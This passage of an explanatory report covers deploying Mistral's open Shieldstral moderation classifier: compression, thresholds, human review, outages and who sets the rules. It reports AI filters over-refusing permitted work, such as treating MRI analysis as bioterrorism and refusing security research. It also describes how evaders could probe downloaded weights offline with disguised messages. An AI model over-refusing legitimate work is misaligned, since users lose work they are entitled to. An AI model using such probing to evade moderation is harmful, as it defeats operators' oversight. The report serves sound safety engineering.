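sahilchachra warns that the 4-bit version can tip a borderline verdict. In a test with seven questions, the 8-bit version gave the same verdicts as the original. The 4-bit version changed one, when its score for whether a picture showed an outdoor landscape fell from 0.59 to 0.50.

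A larger test suggests that such changes are rare. The LiteRT community compared its compressed versions with the original on 200 texts. The 4-bit version changed four or five verdicts, depending on the hardware, and the 8-bit version changed three to five. The original had scored all of the affected texts between about 0.33 and 0.67. Accuracy stayed about the same, so 4 bits should be enough for most text moderation at a threshold of 0.5. An operator who relies on the exact score has more reason to choose 8 bits.

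Compression also lets Shieldstral run on a phone, though slowly. On an iPhone 17 Pro, the LiteRT community's 4-bit version took about 1.8 seconds to judge a 95-token prompt and 10 to 12 seconds to judge an image. Getting a score for text instead of a "yes" or "no" takes about twice as long, and the phone software can't return a score for images.

The surrounding software can cause bigger problems than the compression. The LiteRT software stretches every picture into a square, which lowered the F1 score by 8.5 points in a test on 100 images. Making the pictures square by adding borders instead reduced the loss to 3 points. sahilchachra found that LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, accepted images but never passed them to Shieldstral, so the verdict was the same whatever the picture showed. An operator could miss this fault because the program still returns an answer.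 Testing the finished system on a few images with known answers would reveal it.

### The cost of another question

When two requests begin with the same text, serving programs can reuse the working memory for that text and process only what follows. Shieldstral's requests begin with the system message and the Instruct field, so if an operator keeps these constant, the serving program can process them once, even if the Instruct text is long.

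The document comes after the question, so the program can't reuse its working memory. What the model stores for each token depends on everything before it, and a new question changes that for the whole document. Suppose the system message and Instruct field take 100 tokens, each question takes 20 and the document takes 2,000. Ten questions require the model to process

100 + 10 × (20 + 2,000) = 20,300 tokens.

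If the document came before the question, the total would be 100 + 2,000 + 10 × 20 = 2,300 tokens, about a ninth as many. But Mistral trained the model with the question first, so reversing the order might make it less accurate.

With enough questions, Shieldstral can need more computation than a reasoning model. Shieldstral would process about 5,300 tokens to answer ten questions about a 500-token message. gpt-oss-safeguard could receive all ten policies in one request. If the policies took 1,000 tokens and its reasoning took 300, it would process 1,800 tokens, including the message. Since the two models need similar computation per token, Shieldstral would use roughly three times as much computation in total.

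The user would probably still get an answer sooner from Shieldstral, because a GPU can run the ten requests in parallel. Uncompressed Shieldstral took 9.9 milliseconds per generated token on a GPU in Metabaron6's tests, which are reported in *Shieldstral-1.0-3B-GGUF*, a page of converted versions of the model. At that speed, 300 tokens of reasoning would take about 3 seconds.

An operator can send fewer requests by asking one broad question first and the ten specific ones only if the broad score is high. If 10 per cent of messages reach the second stage, the average falls from ten requests per message to two. But if the broad question misses a violation, the message never reaches the specific questions.

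### One request from start to finish

*Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026) describes BoundaryDesk, a small demonstration service built with the Java framework Quarkus. The service has two entry points, one for public customer support and one for internal security research. Each has its own policy, but the same chat model answers requests to both.

Suppose an engineer asks the security-research assistant for a plan to simulate a password attack in an isolated training lab. The application first sends the request to Shieldstral, which runs on the operator's own GPU. The Instruct field describes the assistant as serving authorised engineers in a controlled lab, and the question is whether the request is unsafe for that assistant.

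If the score is above the threshold, the application blocks the request. Otherwise, the chat model writes a response through Mistral's online service, and Shieldstral checks it before the engineer sees it. A workshop from Quarkus shows a different safety check that also blocks messages before they reach the chat model.

If the operator asks one question per check, each accepted request needs two Shieldstral checks, one on the request and one on the chat model's response. With ten questions, it needs 20. Checking the response also delays it, because the application can't show the words as they arrive unless it checks them in parts.

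The same request at the public support desk would go to Shieldstral with a different policy, which should probably block it. Shieldstral can't verify that a user is an authorised engineer, so the operator has to control who can reach the security-research entry point.

Eisele keeps the policies, thresholds and outage settings in configuration files, so an operator can change them without rewriting the program. A separate endpoint returns the score itself, which the operator can record when setting thresholds. Some of the tests run without a GPU or the model, and can show that the application blocks high scores. Others run the real model on a small set of examples, which is the only way the tests can reveal a badly worded policy.

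Some checks don't need a language model. In *Guardrails with OPA Policies in Quarkus LangChain4j*, Quarkus recommends catching obvious attacks with fixed patterns and calling a model only as a last resort, which saves time and computation.

### Choosing a threshold

The Quarkus workshop uses a threshold of 0.7, which it describes as arbitrary, to detect attempts to override a chat model's instructions. An operator can choose a better threshold by collecting a random sample of the product's messages, having people label them under the policy, and recording Shieldstral's score for each.

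Suppose the sample has 2,000 messages, of which 100 break the rule. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Threshold | Violations caught | Acceptable messages flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96 | 190 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 93 | 133 | 41% | 93% |
| 0.9 | 85 | 57 | 60% | 85% |
| 0.99 | 70 | 19 | 79% | 70% |

The best choice depends on how much worse it is to miss a violation than to flag an acceptable message. If a missed violation is five times as bad, the total cost at each threshold is

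5 × violations missed + acceptable messages flagged.

This gives 210 at 0.3, 168 at 0.5, 132 at 0.9 and 169 at 0.99, so 0.9 is the best of the four. If a missed violation is 30 times as bad, as it might be for threats against children, 0.3 is best. An operator with several questions should repeat the calculation for each one.

When violations are rare, an operator has to label a large sample to find enough of them. On Bluesky, where 2.7 per cent of random posts were unsafe, finding 100 violations would mean labelling about 3,700 posts. Labelling every high-scoring message but only one in ten of the rest would save work, as long as each labelled low-scoring message counts ten times in the totals. Leaving out the low-scoring messages altogether would hide the violations that Shieldstral misses.

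Even 100 violations give only a rough estimate of recall. If Shieldstral catches 85 of them, its true recall could be from about 77 to 91 per cent. The operator should also check the chosen threshold on a second set of labelled messages, because the threshold that did best on the first set may have done so partly by chance. A new question, a compressed version of the model or different hardware can change the scores, so the operator should test again after any of these changes.

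*What Is a Guardrail in AI?*, a guide from the software company Splunk, suggests blocking only high-confidence violations at first and becoming stricter as data from real use comes in. This makes sense for a product where most mistakes would be false alarms. For rules about serious harm, the operator should collect the data before launch, because a high threshold would let more violations through until it was lowered.

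### When to ask a person

An operator can also set two thresholds and have people review the messages that score between them. With the invented figures above, the software might allow messages below 0.3 and block those above 0.99. It would block 89 messages automatically, 19 of them wrongly. It would send 197, or about 10 per cent of the total, to reviewers, and 26 of those would be violations. Another four violations would score below 0.3 and get through.

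Metabaron6 suggests a similar system that uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to decide which content needs a closer look. Entropy is highest at a score of 0.5, but if the operator's threshold is 0.9, the hardest decisions are around 0.9, so two thresholds chosen from labelled data are a better guide.

Images are likely to need more review than text. In the LiteRT community's image test, about a quarter of the pictures scored between 0.27 and 0.73. Text scores are usually closer to 0 or 1, so many of Shieldstral's mistakes on text may never reach a reviewer. Reviewers should also check a small random sample of the messages the software allowed or blocked automatically.

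Forum posts can wait for human review. A chatbot user expects a reply within seconds, so the application could instead send borderline messages to a slower reasoning model or give a cautious answer.

### If the classifier is down

The operator also has to decide whether to let content through ("fail open") or block it ("fail closed") when Shieldstral crashes or takes too long to respond. Splunk recommends failing closed for safety-critical checks. Penserai's *llm guardrails* documentation describes a gateway that checks an application's actions with a language model and also fails closed by default.

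If a product fails closed, blocking every message it can't check, a classifier outage stops the whole product. This may be right for a children's chatbot, but a support desk could keep answering common questions with prewritten text, and a forum could hold new posts until the classifier is working again. If an operator chooses to fail open and let messages through unchecked, the software should save them and run them through Shieldstral later.

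Bhavsar, in *Implementing AI Guardrails*, another Splunk guide, says safety checks should take 50 to 200 milliseconds. Eisele's example waits up to 60 seconds for Shieldstral by default. If the classifier stopped responding without reporting an error, a user could wait a minute before the outage rule took effect.

### Limits on the model card

Mistral warns on the model card that reliability varies across languages and domains because the training data covers some better than others. Its results by language show some of the weaknesses, such as prompts in Arabic and Indonesian. The card doesn't list the weak domains, so an operator in a specialised field such as medicine or law has to test for them. A test sample drawn from all users could hide a problem in one language, so each major language needs its own labelled examples.

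The training data also still contains some bias and wrong labels, according to the card. Changing the threshold can't fix mistakes the model learned from them. If Shieldstral confidently flags a harmless kind of message, the operator may be able to describe an exception in the Instruct field, but should check that this doesn't let real violations through.

Disguised text can make the model less reliable, as HiveTraceLab's tests on altered Russian requests confirmed. People who want to avoid moderation have a reason to disguise their messages, so the error rate on ordinary messages may understate how often Shieldstral misses the disguised ones. When reviewers find disguised messages, the operator can add them to the labelled examples and measure the error rate on them separately.

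Shieldstral is also less reliable on very long documents, and Mistral says in its announcement that it is still working on this. An operator could split a long document into parts and check each one. But a part may look harmless without the rest, and each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

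## What do open weights change about who sets the rules?

An operator who runs Shieldstral writes the policy, chooses the threshold and decides what happens to flagged content. Customers of Mistral's hosted moderation service have less control. They send their text to Mistral, and a different model scores it against categories Mistral has defined.

### From no moderation to an open classifier

Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, came out in 2023 without a safety filter. After the researcher Paul Röttger posted examples of its harmful answers, Mistral added a note to the release page saying the model "does not have any moderation mechanism", according to 404 Media's *260 million AI company releases chatbot that gives detailed instructions on murder*. In the note, Mistral invited the community to help find ways to add guardrails. Mistral had shared the model through a magnet link, which lets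 people download files from one another, so the model would stay available as long as one person kept sharing it.

*Mistral 7B* (2023), Mistral's paper on the model of the same name, suggested that operators could add guardrails through the system prompt and showed that the model could classify content itself. Both measures were optional, so operators decided whether to have any rules.

In November 2024, Mistral launched a hosted moderation service, which it also used in its own chatbot, Le Chat. The service had nine categories that customers couldn't rewrite, ranging from familiar harms such as hate and self-harm to tailored medical, legal and financial advice. Mistral (2024) already described undesirable content as "very specific to a given context", which is close to its later argument for Shieldstral. But it meant the context of the conversation, which the model used to judge the last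 message.

In March 2026, Mistral released a new version that split "dangerous and criminal content" into two categories and added one for jailbreaking, bringing the total to eleven. According to Mistral's *Changelog*, the company also extended custom guardrails to more of its services that month. Custom guardrails let a customer set a separate threshold for each category or switch the category off. They check a user's request before the chat model receives it, but they don't check the response.

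Suppose a bank's chatbot is allowed to explain how index funds work but not to recommend particular shares. The hosted service has a category for detailed or tailored financial advice, and the bank can only make it more or less sensitive. If a detailed explanation of index funds scores as high as a share recommendation, no threshold will separate them. With Shieldstral, the bank can ask, "Does this response recommend buying or selling a particular investment?"

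| | Hosted service (Moderation 2603) | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Mistral's servers | The operator's hardware |
| What it checks | Text | Text and images |
| Who defines the rules | Mistral, in eleven categories | The operator, in a question and instructions |
| What the operator can change | Thresholds and which categories apply | The rules, the threshold and the model itself |
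| Who decides when to update | Mistral | The operator |

Mistral's hosted service doesn't use Shieldstral. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* lists Moderation 2603 as the service's model, and by mid-November 2026 the changelog showed no newer moderation model. According to Mistral's developer guide, operators have to host Shieldstral themselves.

Ponak reports in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Mistral built Shieldstral to screen its fine-tuning data and to moderate Vibe, the assistant that replaced Le Chat in May 2026. If Shieldstral now moderates Vibe, Mistral can write new rules for its own product, while customers of the hosted service choose from eleven categories.

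### Mistral Large 4

In October 2026, Mistral made a similar case for operator control when it introduced Mistral Large 4, a general-purpose model. It argued that refusals by AI providers can block legitimate security research, and that organisations should be able to do this work "under their own policies". In a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then fixing it, Mistral Large 4 scored 82 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task.

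As one of its safeguards, Mistral opened a hosted preview on 6 October but held back the weights while cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested the model. These testers had "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities", so Mistral still decided at this stage who could use the model with fewer restrictions.

Mistral released the weights for Mistral Large 4 on 29 October (Euronews, *Mistral releases latest AI model for download*, 2026), so anyone with enough hardware can now run the model without Mistral's hosted moderation. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) describes the model as a pitch to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. These businesses could use Shieldstral to check Large 4's inputs and outputs, but Mistral can't make them do so.

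### What outsiders can check

Mistral released Shieldstral's weights, a model card, sample code and a technical report. The report, *Shieldstral*, includes the full tree of test categories, the scores for each category and the prompts Mistral used to generate data, but it doesn't name the language models that generated the data. Neither the report nor the model card announces a release of the training data, the test of new policies or the separate checkpoints that Mistral merged.

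| What an outsider might want to know | Can they check? |
|---|---|
| How Shieldstral judges a particular text or image | Yes, by running it |
| Whether its scores on public benchmarks are right | Partly, because Mistral hasn't published the exact questions and instructions it used |
| Whether it scores 91.3 per cent on Mistral's test of new policies | No, but they can build a similar test |
| Whether its training data overlaps with the benchmarks | No |
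| Whether merging the checkpoints helped | Not without training similar checkpoints |

Building a similar test would be harder than the report suggests. Mistral says it used one fixed question for each category, but the report gives two versions of the question about physical violence. In the main example, the question is whether a text describes "any form of deliberate physical harm", while in an appendix it is always "Does this message contain physical violence or assault?" The language model may have written the first version during generation. Without the test set, an outsider can't tell which wording produced the published score.

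Even so, the weights allow much more scrutiny than a hosted service would. Majumdar and colleagues didn't need Mistral's cooperation to measure how often Shieldstral flagged acceptable Bluesky posts, and another team can repeat their test on the same model years from now. Researchers can also compare Shieldstral's parameters with those of the public base model to study what the safety training changed.

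Mistral's other open models have similar gaps. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found downloadable weights for Mistral Large 3, but no training code and no datasheet for the training data. "Open weights" therefore describes these models more accurately than "open source", if open source means outsiders can see how a model was made.

### The licence

The Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use, modify and redistribute Shieldstral, as long as they keep the required notices and mark the files they change. The license doesn't ban particular uses, but Mistral's model card adds that users must not infringe anyone else's rights, including intellectual property rights.

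OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0 too, but Meta and Google attach more conditions to their models. Llama Guard 4 is covered by the Llama 4 licence, which includes an acceptable-use policy and requires the largest technology companies to get separate permission from Meta. ShieldGemma is covered by Google's Gemma terms, which also prohibit certain uses. Operators of ShieldGemma have to follow these terms even though the model accepts their own moderation policies. Operators of Llama Guard 4 have to follow Meta's rules, and Mistral classes that model as not designed for custom policies.

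### What operators gain and take on

An operator that runs Shieldstral locally doesn't have to send users' messages to a moderation company. This is useful for a hospital or a law firm, though less so if the chat model itself runs on someone else's servers.

The operator can also keep the same version indefinitely. Mistral warns customers of its hosted service that it intends to keep improving the model and that rules based on the scores may need recalibration. An operator who had tuned a threshold on thousands of labelled messages might have to retune it. With Shieldstral, the operator can record exactly which weights it tested. For example, majentik, in *Shieldstral-1.0-3B-MLX-6bit*, gives the exact revision of Mistral's model used to make a compressed version.

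A downloaded copy of Shieldstral doesn't improve on its own. If someone finds a way around it, the operator has to notice, install a better version if Mistral releases one, and repeat the tests. People who want to evade moderation can download the same weights and try thousands of disguised messages on their own computers. They may not know the operator's exact question or threshold, but a message that scores very low on several similar questions has a good chance of getting through.

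The operator is also responsible for writing a clear policy, and an example in Mistral's own developer guide shows how easily this can go wrong. In the example, Shieldstral moderates a children's educational platform using a policy question that is missing a verb. It asks whether a prompt could "the result of the prompt language or themes inappropriate for children under 10". Shieldstral gives a request for a scary story about monsters a score of 0.531. Mistral uses this to show how a borderline score can pass one threshold and fail another, but the garbled question may have affected the score as much as the request did.

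Asking about each kind of harm separately can make a policy clearer. In another example, a message calls someone an idiot and warns that they will get "what's coming to you". Shieldstral scores it 0.998 for harassment, 0.798 for threats and 0.007 for hate speech. The operator still has to decide whether 0.798 is enough to treat the message as a threat. The Apache 2.0 license comes without a warranty, so an operator who gets this wrong can't expect Mistral to take responsibility.

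### Would Shieldstral have helped users of Claude Fable 5?

The Decoder presents Shieldstral as a way to avoid the kind of over-blocking that Claude Fable 5 users complained about. Besides the physicist's complaint about the word "nuclear", some users reported that the filter treated MRI scan analysis as bioterrorism. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tightened the filter after finding a safety problem, and says the filter has blocked harmless coding tasks more often since then.

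A hospital that ran its own chat model could use Shieldstral with a policy that allowed questions about MRI scans and nuclear medicine. It could test the policy on real requests and change the wording if Shieldstral flagged too many harmless ones. But a hospital that pays for Claude can't replace Anthropic's filter with Shieldstral. It can only add Shieldstral as a second filter, which would block more requests.

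Anthropic also has a reason not to let customers rewrite the filter. A rule against helping with biological weapons protects people outside the hospital, and a customer who wanted to build such a weapon would remove the rule. Operator-written policies make more sense for matters such as swearing, which mostly affect the operator's own users.

When a developer keeps control of its model, users also lose some privacy. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has to keep Fable 5's inputs and outputs for its safety review, for up to 30 days, or two years if a user breaks the rules. An operator of Shieldstral decides what to store, although it may need to keep some messages to handle appeals and measure mistakes.

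### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Mistral released Shieldstral as an "inaugural member" of the Open Secure AI Alliance, according to Mistral's announcement. The alliance had launched a week earlier with more than 100 partners, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. TechRadar's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the founding members.

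The alliance mainly aims to improve cybersecurity by developing and sharing open tools. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* gives the example of an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Closed AI tools refused to help with the investigation because they couldn't tell defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

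This is a good argument for giving defenders access to capable open models, but it has little bearing on content moderation. Shieldstral couldn't have investigated the intrusion, though it could help an organisation decide what its own security assistant should answer, as in Eisele's BoundaryDesk example.

NVIDIA's announcement of the alliance lists no duties for members. It describes contributions from some companies, such as software for verifying the identity of AI agents, but doesn't require Mistral to publish training data, submit to outside tests or keep Shieldstral up to date. The alliance also asks policymakers not to impose blanket restrictions on open models. Many of its members sell or depend on such models, so they have a commercial interest in that request as well as a security one.

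### The ROOST Model Community

ROOST, a nonprofit that develops open-source tools for online safety, runs a Model Community for developers and users of open safety models. Shieldstral joined about a week after its release, alongside gpt-oss-safeguard, the text classifier CoPE-B and a model for suicide prevention.

ROOST also provides software that operators can use with these models. Coop is a console for human reviewers, and Osprey applies automatic rules. An operator could send messages with uncertain Shieldstral scores to Coop and let Osprey act on the clearest cases. The community offers example policies, called policy packs, as a starting point for operators.

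Ponak invites people to attend office hours, ask questions and share policies, but mentions no obligations for Mistral. Shieldstral users who join can compare results with each other, and if enough take part, that could matter more in practice than a formal commitment from Mistral.

### Should operators write the rules?

ROOST argues that operators should write their own policies because the people who run a community usually understand it better than a model developer does. Ponak calls this "pluralism at work" and reports that the vast majority of open safety models that joined the community or came out in 2026 are policy-adaptive. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, similarly argues in the same article that safety tools should be "governed by your policy".

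This only works if the model follows the policy. Ponak acknowledges that a model can do well on a safety benchmark because its built-in judgment happens to match the rules, and then fail when an operator's rules are different. In ROOST's testing, Shieldstral did better with detailed, explicit policies than with short ones. Ponak gives no figures, but if this is right, Mistral's one-sentence policies may be poor examples for operators to copy. It also makes the long policy a less likely cause of Shieldstral's many false alarms on Bluesky.

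Mistral still has some influence over the rules. An operator can ban "harassment", but Shieldstral learned what harassment looks like from datasets that Mistral chose and labels that another language model filtered. The operator can correct some of this by writing a detailed definition in the Instruct field. If that doesn't work, the operator can fine-tune the model on its own labelled examples. The licence allows this, but it takes more skill than writing a definition.

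Some people object that open models are less safe because users can remove their guardrails. NVIDIA replies that closed models can be misused too, and that developers should combine openness with strong safeguards, testing and rules against malicious use. This reply is only partly convincing, because a company that hosts a closed model can update its filter or cut off an abusive customer, while a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

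The objection applies more to Mistral Large 4 than to Shieldstral, which only gives scores and doesn't write harmful instructions. An operator who removes Shieldstral still has the chat model's own safety training, just as they would if the classifier had never existed. The greater risk with Shieldstral may be that people use it to enforce bad rules. A government could use it to score posts on whether they criticise its leaders, then delete those with high scores. Shieldstral's low cost and flexibility would be as useful for this as for finding threats, and its Apache 2.0 licence doesn't forbid it.

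Users have no direct say in an operator's rules, but open weights could make those rules easier to challenge. If a platform published its policy, its threshold and the version of Shieldstral it used, a user could run a deleted post through the same model and check the score, though small differences between computers might change a borderline result. The licence doesn't require platforms to publish these details, and doing so would also help people evade the filter.

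Small operators may not have the time or expertise to write a good policy. ROOST's policy packs could help by letting a volunteer-run forum start with rules that experienced moderators had already tested. But if many forums copied the same pack unchanged, the people who wrote it would set the rules for all of them, much as the developer of a fixed taxonomy does.
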